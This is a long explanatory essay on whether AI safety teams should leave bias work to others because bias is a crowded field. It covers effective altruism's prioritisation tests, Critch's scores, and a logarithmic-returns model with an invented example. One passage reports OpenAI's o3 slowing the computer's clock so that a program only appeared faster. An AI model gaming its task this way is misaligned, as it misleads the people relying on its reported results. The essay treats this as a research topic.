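# The neglectedness argument for leaving bias work out of AI safety teams

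## The argument and the background it needs

The neglectedness argument is the claim that safety teams at AI companies should leave bias work to others because plenty of people already do it. A safety team works on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend) or catastrophic risk (the risk of very large or irreversible harm, such as AI-assisted weapons or loss of human control over AI). Bias work means measuring and reducing unfair treatment or demeaning portrayal of social groups by AI systems. The argument has four steps, each raising a different question.

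1. An extra person does more good on a problem where fewer people already work. The question is how quickly the value of additional work falls as a field fills up.
2. Bias work has many people and alignment has few. This is a matter of counting papers, staff and money, and the counts have moved since 2020.
3. So a safety team should spend its places on alignment. Here the argument passes from a whole field to a single company, and it is open to doubt whether neglect in the field says much about neglect in the company. There is also the question of whether a company that releases a biased model owes a remedy to the people the model harms.
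4. Other people will cover bias. That depends on whether outsiders can do the work without help from inside the company, and on what happens when many institutions all expect someone else to do it.

A supporter of the neglectedness argument can believe that biased systems do serious harm and still think that one more researcher would contribute more by working on alignment.

### Effective altruism and its three tests

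The reasoning comes largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct careers and money to where they do the most good. According to Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, the movement began with practical ways to reduce global poverty. Many of its thinkers have since turned to existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Advanced AI is prominent among these risks.

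The movement popularised three tests for choosing between problems. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains them. Scale is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Solvability is how easy it would be to make progress, which one can estimate by asking how much of the problem would go away if the effort on it doubled. Neglectedness is how few people already work on the problem, or how little money it already receives.

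Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The guide's example is a charity, Malaria Consortium, which first sends treatments to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine is scarcest. As it raises more money, it moves on to regions with less malaria, and each further donation saves fewer lives. As a rule of thumb, if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder.

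The three factors roughly multiply together, so a problem that is ten times bigger than another and ten times more crowded scores about the same. Crowding alone therefore can't decide between problems, and the result depends heavily on the exact formula for marginal value (the good done by one more person or dollar, given what others already spend). A footnote in the same guide gives an exception to the rule, which is that returns can increase, especially within organisations or when fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue. The rule is meant for broad problem areas, and a safety team is an organisation or part of one, so the exception may apply to it.

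The movement's best-known ranking, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, also does not supply the comparison with bias. In it, loss of control of advanced AI nearly ties for first with AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics. The guide estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, compared with millions on climate change or global health. It gives no figure for bias research, so anyone who says that more people work on bias than on alignment needs evidence from elsewhere.

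### What bias work consists of

Hiring is a good example because the method is decades old and easy to follow. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote pairs of invented candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Fourteen language models then assessed the candidates one at a time, answering yes or no to a phone screen. The researchers also switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so a difference within a pair is evidence that the name affected the answer.

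The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American firms had found a gap of 1.6 points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points in one small model from Meta. Gao and colleagues count the reversal as a failure too, since a fair screener would favour neither group. They suggest that changes in the later stages of training produced it, but they measured only the models' answers, and they tested only one model from before 2024.

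Results of this kind can also depend on the wording of the prompt. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had models write emails telling applicants whether they had got the job, and varied the applicant's first name. In many settings the models were more likely to accept White applicants than Hispanic ones, but the order of the groups changed with the wording. Bias therefore has to be measured again for every new model and every new use, so a field with many people in it can still have a great deal left to do.

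Bias also occurs outside hiring. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cites face-analysis software with higher error rates for some groups, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and language models that are covertly biased against speakers of certain dialects. Research on these problems belongs to AI ethics, the research community that studies fairness, accountability, privacy and harms to people from AI systems in use. That community also studies surveillance, the treatment of workers and the environmental impact of data centres, so a headcount of AI ethics researchers will overstate the number who work on bias.

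### What alignment and catastrophic-risk work consists of

Alignment research exists because developers cannot write the behaviour they want directly into a modern AI system. They watch what the system does in training and adjust its internal settings to make good results more likely. But some results only look good. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 model was asked to make a program run faster. It instead slowed the computer's clock a thousandfold, which made the program appear to run faster.

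Researchers call this reward hacking, and it was one of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda. Another was scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. Two lines of research have developed since then. AI control researchers look for ways to constrain a system that might behave harmfully, and interpretability researchers study how models work internally.

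Work on catastrophic risk overlaps with this but starts from the harm it aims to prevent. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish frontier safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities that trigger extra safeguards. Silva reports that these policies converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends it to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use. So a company can include bias in such a policy. Silva traces the usual omission to the safety movement's intellectual roots, but it is equally consistent with a belief that bias is less severe, that another department handles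 it, or that outsiders are dealing with it adequately.

### How two communities formed

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly come from different backgrounds. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape human control. Effective altruism later shaped the field's priorities. AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies. Much of its evidence came from studies of systems already in use, such as face analysis and health software, and it developed its own conferences, including the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers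 tend to look for an existing inequality that the system has picked up and spread.

By 2020 people commonly described the split with two labels, "near-term" for bias, privacy and the like, and "long-term" for the effects of much more advanced AI. Some in the near-term camp called the long-term worries a distraction from real problems, and some in the long-term camp replied that their problems dwarfed the rest. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels hide more than they show, because they bundle together four separate choices:

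- whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future;
- whether to prefer well-understood problems or accept speculative ones;
- whether to look at harms of every size or only at the largest.

A biased hiring system can have both near-term and long-term features. The technology is current and the harm is fairly well understood, but if many employers use the system for decades, the effect on inequality could be very long-lasting. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise this possibility and worry that researchers overlook it because it falls between the near-term and long-term camps.

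Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's case did not depend on its coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides actually disagreed about how important and tractable the problem is today.

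Both researchers chose to work mainly on the medium- and long-term effects of current and near-future systems, and the main reason they gave was that others had neglected this area. Effective altruists have used the same test to steer people towards alignment, but these two used it to choose a topic that includes the lasting effects of biased systems. The result of the test depends on how one defines a problem before counting the people working on it.

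There is some evidence that the split extends to collaboration too. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. However, they sorted papers and authors by counting keywords, and this method classed 51% of the authors with at least two papers as mixed rather than as specialists in either field. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue more broadly in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the two-camp picture leaves out people who agree with parts of both sides or with neither.

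Bristow and colleagues also describe a dispute over resources that bears on the neglectedness argument. Critics on the ethics side say that money, students and government attention have gone to existential risk at the expense of present harms. People on the alignment side dispute that this imbalance exists. Each community can sincerely regard itself as neglected, and determining which is right, or whether the answer has changed over time, requires figures on money and staff.

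### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that a safety team should not work on bias may mean that bias matters less, that other people already cover it better, or that it belongs to a different team. Only the second is the neglectedness argument.

The claim that bias matters less is about scale, which is a different reason from neglectedness for leaving bias work aside. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told Rolling Stone in 2023 that machines much smarter than people would be "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", a remark that Silva quotes and disputes. *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?*, an answer for newcomers on the website AISafety.info, calls bias a real problem that deserves serious consideration, but explains that the site concentrates on existential risk because its writers think the danger is imminent and of the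 greatest importance. Neither argument depends on how many people work on each problem.

The claim that bias belongs to a different team is about skills and the division of labour. *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, a forum post, contains a version of this claim, that the technical task of building a system well aligned with its operators' intentions is "very different from 'AI ethics'" and that confusing the two has plausibly drawn thought away from alignment. One could believe this even if nobody worked on bias, and would then naturally conclude that somebody should set up a bias team.

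Unlike Hinton's comparison and the point about different skills, the neglectedness argument depends on there being bias researchers outside the AI companies. If they all changed careers tomorrow, the argument would lose its main premise. The same reasoning would then support hiring people to work on bias, provided the problem is large and solvable enough.

The two claims are easy to confuse because effective altruists multiply scale by neglectedness, so people who use their tests often mention both in one sentence. As a result, an objection to one claim may be mistaken for an objection to the other. Evidence that biased systems ruin lives counts against the view that bias matters less, but not against the staffing claim. A count showing that safety research has outgrown ethics research weakens the staffing claim, but it is not an objection to someone who, like Hinton, was talking about the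 size of the threat.

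## Who has made the argument, and what other reasons were given

Effective altruists and alignment researchers have stated the neglectedness argument explicitly on internet forums, usually in a sentence or two. In 2020 Andrew Critch, a researcher on existential risk from AI, rated fairness research low on neglectedness, but he also thought it helped prevent catastrophe and did not advise safety researchers to avoid it. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it leaves bias out of a safety team's work because enough other people work on it, so anyone who attributes that reasoning to a company is inferring it from how the company divides its work.

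### Statements on the forums

An overview of AI safety funding from the early 2020s gives a typical version of the argument. It calls work on unemployment, bias, fairness and misinformation highly valuable, but says these problems are probably less neglected than existential risk because they are visible and close at hand. This is a guess about staffing based on publicity, and a problem can be in the news for years without many people working on it. The overview also says existential risk matters far more, but acknowledges that this reason depends partly on longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in what people do now.

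Another contributor made the case to technology executives and machine-learning researchers. The contributor suggested that AI researchers could behave like climate scientists, some of whom study the future collapse of ice shelves while others study the storms that already happen, without fighting over whose work matters more. But so few resources had gone into alignment, compared with nearer-term research, that many experts thought alignment deserved more attention for the time being. This version of the argument stops working once the resources even out. Like the funding writer, this contributor compared whole fields and did not discuss how a company should use its own staff.

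The evidence on these forums was often impressionistic. In a 2022 discussion of why so few people worried about AI, one participant said that a larger share of machine-learning researchers worked on near-term ethics than on safety. The participant cited the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency as a sign of the ethics field's size, but did not know whether safety had a comparable one. Another participant argued that present harms were the overlooked ones, because AI does most damage to poor and vulnerable people, few of whom are in effective altruism or technical universities, where they could raise the alarm. Others answered that a misaligned system would threaten everyone. That is true, but it is a point about scale and does not show which problem gets less attention.

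### Critch's scores

In 2020 Critch published scores out of ten for ten areas of AI research, to help students and researchers who were thinking of changing fields. He was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley, and had earlier been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's alignment organisation.

Helpfulness to existential safety is how far work in an area would help stop AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. Educational value is how much a researcher would learn about that problem from working in the area. Critch scored neglect for 2015, for 2020 and, as a forecast, for 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". The table keeps his order, roughly from the areas involving the fewest people and AI systems to those involving the most.

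| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training AI systems that interact) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (teaching AI systems what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
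| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch therefore agreed with the staffing claim. Fairness had been relatively neglected in 2015, but by 2020 it was "not a particularly neglected area at the moment", because so many people were excited about it, and he expected it to keep growing. But he did not think alignment as a whole was short of people. He gave preference learning, which he treated as part of alignment, scores of 1 for neglect and 1 for helpfulness. By his scores, someone who moved from preference learning to fairness in 2020 would have entered a less crowded area and done more for existential safety.

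Critch did not combine his scores. Multiplying each area's helpfulness score by its 2020 neglect score, a crude version of the effective altruists' method, puts accountability first of ten with 56, fairness seventh with 18, and preference learning last with 1. This gives some support to a safety researcher who picks interpretability over fairness, but not to a general preference for alignment.

His reason for the 6 concerns what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on developers to produce or avoid some large effect on society, such as "AI technology should be fair" or "AI technology should not lead to human extinction." Lawmakers and professional bodies usually impose a standard only if it looks technically achievable. A company can therefore resist a demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it, and that claim is easier to maintain when the methods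 are ten years away than when they are one. It becomes harder to defend once researchers have published a method or another company has adopted one.

Critch thought that research on fairness and interpretability was already doing this for demands that people were making at the time, and that this made AI governance as a whole more legitimate, including the parts that deal with extinction. His example of a company answering a demand was Twitter's civic integrity policy, which he saw as a response to pressure from employees and the public. The example supports the claim that companies respond to pressure, but the step from progress on fairness to rules against catastrophe is his prediction.

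He also thought fairness research was good practice for larger problems, because researchers have to work out how to encode a value that serves a whole society and that people can broadly accept. He considered it unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say, and he hoped that attention to fairness would work against the concentration of power in a few hands.

Critch gave fairness research a low neglect score, but he added that most fairness researchers did not have existential safety in mind. He considered fairness research in the service of safety for society as a whole to be "quite neglected", and this was the part of the field he most wanted people to join. He had a similar problem with human-robot interaction, which he gave 4 for neglect in 2020 because he wanted nearly all AI researchers to move towards it. He said he would have given it 3 based only on the size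 of the field. Neglect can mean that few people work on something or that fewer people work on it than should, and the two meanings can lead to different advice.

The most contested part of Critch's scoring was the low mark for alignment. He thought that progress on alignment would help companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving society less time to agree on rules. Some alignment researchers replied that companies might release badly aligned systems anyway, so better methods could still prevent disaster. They also argued that fairness depends on alignment methods, because engineers have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the system towards it and check that the training holds up in new situations. If they are right, Critch marked preference learning and robustness too low. That would strengthen the case for alignment work without lowering the value he put on fairness.

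### Two lists of safety problems

In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Thomas Woodside applied the effective altruists' three tests to safety research. They rated twelve areas from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability (solvability). The areas included honest AI, cooperation between AI systems, and the detection of hidden harmful behaviour.

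Hendrycks and Woodside's list does not include fairness and bias. They did not give a reason, and they did not claim to cover all of AI safety. They chose problems that researchers could study by experiment without making AI systems more capable in general, and they explained each one in terms of existential risk. Someone could leave out fairness on those grounds without having any view about how many people work on it.

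Hendrycks and Woodside's ratings are also evidence that crowding alone did not disqualify a problem. Adversarial robustness, which is about protecting systems from inputs designed to fool them, got one dot for neglectedness because many researchers already worked on it, but it stayed on the list with three dots for importance. Transparency, their name for work on understanding what happens inside models, also stayed on the list, with only one dot each for neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Woodside used neglectedness to describe problems they already considered important, whereas people making the neglectedness argument use it to leave a problem out of a team's work.

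They also looked for gaps inside crowded areas. Few people studied adversarial robustness in larger systems, for example, because academics lacked the computing power. The same could be true of fairness, even if hundreds of academics work on it.

One reader questioned cooperative AI's three-dot rating for neglectedness, which was given because there were "few researchers working in this area". They pointed out that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. Both could be right, since most of those papers probably had little to do with existential risk. But fairness would also look neglected if one counted only papers written with existential risk in mind, and Critch called that kind of fairness work neglected.

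The earlier agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and is one of the closest things to an early industry statement on the scope of safety work. It covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues supported work on fairness and other social effects of AI, but treated accidents as a different class of problem. Near the end they listed fairness with privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems, and wrote that research on these topics had "both urgency and great promise". They did not say that fairness already had enough people working on it.

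*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not draw a sharp line between accidents and bias. It proposed building a speech recogniser that knows when it is likely to be wrong, and testing it on noisy and accented speech. A recogniser that works well for one accent and badly for another is a standard example of bias. The lead author, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, made a similar connection in the summer of 2016, just after he had moved from Google to OpenAI. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute (Conn 2016, *Transcript*), he explained how he had become interested in safety. He mentioned speech systems that did well on unaccented American speakers and terribly on others. He also said that his worry about systems that fail unpredictably had been reinforced when Google's photo classifier labelled people of colour as gorillas.

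At least one founder of the technical agenda, Amodei, counted a notorious case of racial bias among his reasons for working on safety. He saw the mislabelling as the result of a flawed classifier and flawed training data together, which is how an engineer would describe many other accidents.

### What companies have said

If companies used the neglectedness argument, it would probably appear where they explain what their safety teams are for. The documents that come closest to making it give other reasons or none. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team, for instance, left bias to other work at OpenAI, not to a well-staffed outside field. Most frontier safety frameworks omit discrimination, but that omission alone isn't a stated reason.

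Staff may have made the argument in private. Many people in AI safety read the same forums, and a manager could apply the reasoning to hiring without writing it down, but this is speculation. Critics mostly accuse the alignment side of dismissing or overlooking current problems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that some people who work on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider the immediate problems". Piper (2022) quoted him in the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, and added that people in the alignment camp often did not know what problems the ethics researchers were working on. Neither attitude amounts to the neglectedness argument, because minimising bias is a claim about its severity, and people who have never considered bias are in no position to judge whether the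 field has enough people.

### Severity

Many people want safety teams to keep a narrow remit for reasons unrelated to headcounts, most commonly the severity of other risks. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, described an extreme form of this argument. He jokingly divided the alignment movement into an "Orthodox" branch, which he associated with Yudkowsky, and a "Reform" branch. In *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, he said Orthodox believers tend to think that a few elite engineers will decide within a decade or two whether humanity survives. On that view, even climate change and the future of American democracy matter little by comparison, and bias would presumably matter even less.

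Aaronson thought that a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies belonged to the Reform branch, so the extreme view may not be typical of people on safety teams. But a milder version is enough to support a narrow remit. If loss of control is even moderately likely and would be irreversible, a manager could reasonably want a few people to think about nothing else. The manager would still have to explain who inside the company should deal with bias.

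### Precise terms

Another reason is that different problems need different names. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reported for the news site Semafor that the term had come to cover everything from human extinction to the diversity of the people in AI-generated images. Yudkowsky told him that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and that people should think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, also asked for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

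Some of the confusion was real. Häggström (2024) recounts that Aaronson thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing until shortly before he joined OpenAI, and then discovered that the two communities despised each other. But the two fields can have separate names without having separate teams. A hospital has different names for cardiology and oncology and employs both kinds of doctor, and a single safety team could likewise keep separate lists of bias problems and extinction problems.

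Critch also wanted precise terms but drew the line elsewhere. He used "AI safety" for getting AI systems to avoid risks in general, including the risks of self-driving cars, and "existential safety" for the extreme cases. His definition of AI safety therefore doesn't exclude work on bias. Yudkowsky guessed that people in the AI bias field, most of whom he thought scornful of extinction risk, were broadening the term to kill off the work against that risk. Albergotti's article contains no evidence for this guess.

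### Fear of politicisation

The diversity of AI-generated images was controversial that month because Google's Gemini model had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black. Albergotti reported a worry in the industry that the term "safety" would lose its meaning and power if it absorbed such disputes. A panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI had just discussed what the term should cover. One attendee told him of a concern that a broad definition groups political matters such as content moderation with non-political ones such as bioweapons, and that conservatives would come to equate AI safety with "woke AI".

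Albergotti shared the worry. He compared the situation to a workplace safety regulator that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argued that no agency, organisation or profession has the capacity to deal with every effect of AI, and that the people who guard against bioweapons probably shouldn't also be responsible for the diversity of image generators. His point about capacity resembles the neglectedness argument, since both start from a shortage of staff. But Albergotti did not claim that other people were already handling bias, and his reasoning would apply just as well if nobody were.

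Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed the history. She said that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems. She added that the issues in the broader American definition, such as young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, had some support from both parties. Her examples did not include racial and gender bias, the subject the other side feared most, so her reply defends a broad definition well but does little to calm that fear.

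The weight this fear deserves depends on whether safety researchers actually lose money or influence when they are associated with bias work. Albergotti reported the worry without giving a case in which that had happened. If the danger is political, a company could address it by giving bias work its own team and budget, so the fear is a reason to separate the work but not to assign fewer people to it.

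### The complaint about public relations

According to Piper, many alignment researchers saw much of the ethics work that companies already did as "basically just glorified public relations", which let companies claim to care about ethics and avoid embarrassment without changing the direction of AI development. She noted that they often said the same about others in the alignment camp, whose work they thought mainly made AI more powerful.

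Many ethics researchers had a related complaint, that companies did not take their work seriously. Meredith Whittaker, who used to work on AI ethics at Google, joked in 2020 that her joke about AI ethics needed approval from public relations, the lawyers and the company's partners in the Department of Defense. Piper also cited surveys in which most AI ethics experts did not expect the top companies to start putting moral and social concerns first.

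Piper reported that fewer companies had teams working on alignment than on ethics. This is weaker support for the neglectedness argument if, as the complaint about public relations holds, company ethics teams mostly produce reassurance, because counting their members then overstates how much work anyone is doing to reduce bias. A person can't consistently dismiss those teams as public relations and also cite them as proof that enough people work on bias. Someone who cites academics instead avoids this contradiction, but has to show that academics can do the work from outside the companies.

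People have since raised the same suspicion about safety teams. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted on his blog, the technology industry embraces both "ethics" and "safety" largely to reassure the public, and neither is likely to make a difference once it conflicts with money. A doctoral student at Berkeley argued in *The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI, that alignment research seemed badly equipped to address suffering that is widespread, concrete and acute. In her view, much of what is called alignment was solving the old problem of how to build a product. If she is right, a count of alignment researchers needs the same discount as a count of company ethicists, and alignment could be even more neglected than the usual figures suggest.

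## How neglectedness enters the calculation

Effective altruists can turn their three tests into an estimate of marginal value by putting numbers on them. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each test as a ratio:

- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
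- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person (or dollar)

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person, because "share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel.

Suppose 200 people work on a problem, so one more person increases the staff by 0.5%. Suppose also that 1% more staff would solve another 0.05% of the problem, and that solving 1% of it does 10 units of good. The extra person then does 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of good. The neglectedness term is 1/R, where R is the number of people already working on the problem.

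*Against neglectedness*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, calls splitting marginal value into these factors a trick, because the middle terms cancel and one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, also notes that under idealised definitions the product equals expected value, so the factors stop being rules of thumb. 80,000 Hours splits marginal value up because it is hard to estimate directly and the parts are easier.

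The formula is true by definition, so it can't be evidence that people do more good in emptier fields. Whether they do depends on solvability. If 1% more staff solves about the same share of the problem in a small field as in a large one, a newcomer does more good in the small field. If problems in small fields also tend to be harder, that advantage shrinks or disappears.

### Why one more person adds about S/R

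The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort brings the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* that this holds in fields made up of many separate problems.

His argument works only if the problems vary enormously in difficulty, the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Suppose a field has ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take ten person-years, and ten that take a hundred. People who start with the easiest will spend 10 person-years on the first batch, 100 on the next and 1,000 on the last. Each batch does about as much good as the one before but takes ten times as much work.

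In such a field, the total value of the work is S × ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm and S combines scale and solvability. If two problems are equally solvable, their values of S differ only because of scale. One more person raises the total by S × ln(1 + 1/R), which is close to S/R unless the field is tiny. With 30 people already in the field, the exact increase is 0.0328 × S and the approximation is 0.0333 × S.

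Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year had stayed roughly level while research spending grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, although he accepted that it could have other causes. He called his rule a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, and said it breaks down at the very start and end of a field.

Cotton-Barratt also modeled the case where people can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In his simple model of a hundred problems, each 5% harder than the last, raising total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of further work by a factor of about 1.4, while the logarithmic rule predicts a factor of 2. He suspected that the difference came from the model's fixed list of problems, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

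### An invented example

Suppose 300 people work on bias and 30 on alignment, and the two problems are equally large and equally solvable, with S = 300 for both. These numbers are made up to divide easily. The last two rows of the table change one assumption each.

| Problem | S | People already there (R) | Value of one more person (S/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Alignment | 300 | 30 | 10 |
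| Alignment, if its scale is one-tenth as large | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Alignment, if its staff grows to 300 | 300 | 300 | 1 |

According to the neglectedness argument, an extra alignment researcher adds ten times as much as an extra bias researcher. But that lead disappears if alignment is one-tenth as large a problem as bias, so neglectedness alone never settles the choice. Someone who thinks alignment matters 1,000 times more than bias would choose it even if 3,000 people worked on alignment and only 30 on bias, so their real reason is scale.

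The example also doesn't support moving everyone out of the bias field. Each person who moves to alignment makes the next move less worthwhile, and with equal S there is no further gain once both fields have 165 people. In general, logarithmic returns imply that staff should be in proportion to S, so every problem with any value should get some staff. A dialogue in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* applies the same rule to a cause that is 300 times larger than another but 100 times less tractable, and concludes that the smaller cause should get a third as much as the larger.

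A tenfold difference in staff is not large by the standards of people who use this method. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, so the gap in the example is two points. It treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of a hundred.

Forum discussions are often less careful. *Against neglectedness* reports repeated conversations in which people dismissed climate change just by saying that it wasn't very neglected, and *Neglectedness is overrated* criticizes effective altruists for taking a cause's high profile as a reason not to worry about it. A draft reply, *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (importance, tractability and neglectedness), suggests that many critics are attacking the informal version of the tests. That may be a sound defense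 of the formula, but people mostly make the neglectedness argument about bias informally, by saying that the field has enough people without giving a figure for S.

The answer can also depend on how broadly someone defines a problem. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, because it is one of its unusually promising parts. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to use the same definition when they estimate scale and neglectedness. Someone who counted everybody working in AI ethics but weighed only the harm done by biased systems would underestimate the value of bias work.

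### Fields that are too small

Because S/R grows as R shrinks, it is highest for problems that almost nobody works on, and these are often bad places to start. *A cause can be too neglected*, a post by an animal welfare writer, describes the difficulties of working on problems such as the treatment of baitfish. There is no earlier research to build on, everyone in a new organisation is a beginner, and potential supporters have never heard of the problem.

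In another forum post, Feng argues that returns usually follow an S-shaped curve, with little progress at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. His example is solar power, which attracts enormous investment but produces only about 7% of the world's electricity. He thinks solar is at the start of its growth phase, so more money could still lower costs and speed up adoption.

A commenter on the baitfish post replies that people should ask about the size of the investment, since one person may achieve almost nothing where ten would get past the set-up costs. 80,000 Hours says that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas, and that even in tiny fields newcomers produce useful information about whether the problem is solvable. It accepts that increasing returns are more likely inside organisations.

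The alignment field in the invented example has only 30 people. 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales, although it isn't sure, and Cotton-Barratt's rule breaks down at the start of a field. So the formula may give alignment its biggest advantage at the field size where it is least reliable. For the same reason, a company that hires one bias researcher and gets little from the hire hasn't learned much about what five would achieve.

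Some problems produce benefits only when someone solves them completely. *Against neglectedness* gives the examples of vaccines and "friendly AI", if any small error in a powerful system's aims would be disastrous. Somebody has to do the hard final part, so every hour of work toward it is equally valuable, however many people have already contributed. The best reply is in an earlier paper, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014). Nobody knows in advance how much work such a problem needs. If the amount could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being enough, so the expected returns are roughly logarithmic after all.

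Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that returns don't fall off steeply in work against existential risk. Raising a system's reliability from 99% to 99.9% makes a permanent catastrophe ten times less likely, which on a simple model means that civilisation lasts ten times longer on average. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% multiplies its lifetime by ten again. If each step also takes ten times as much work as the last, the two effects cancel, and an extra researcher is worth the same however many there already are. If Hendrycks and Mazeika are right, companies should keep hiring alignment researchers even after the field fills up, and the small number working in it now doesn't affect the case for hiring more.

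### Problems that people avoid for good reasons

Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but only a handful of institutes try to prevent its underlying causes. 80,000 Hours cites ageing as a warning against relying on neglectedness alone, since it is neglected partly because many scientists think the problem is extremely hard. Neglectedness is a good sign only when other people avoid a problem for bad reasons.

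*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* works this objection out in a small model. If all other donors shared your values, knew what you know and gave where their money did the most good, they would move money between causes until an extra dollar did equal good in each. The amount a cause receives would then not help you decide where to give. Real donors don't meet these conditions, but if they know even a little that you don't, a poorly funded cause is slightly more likely to be a bad one, and the advantage of neglected causes is smaller than S/R implies.

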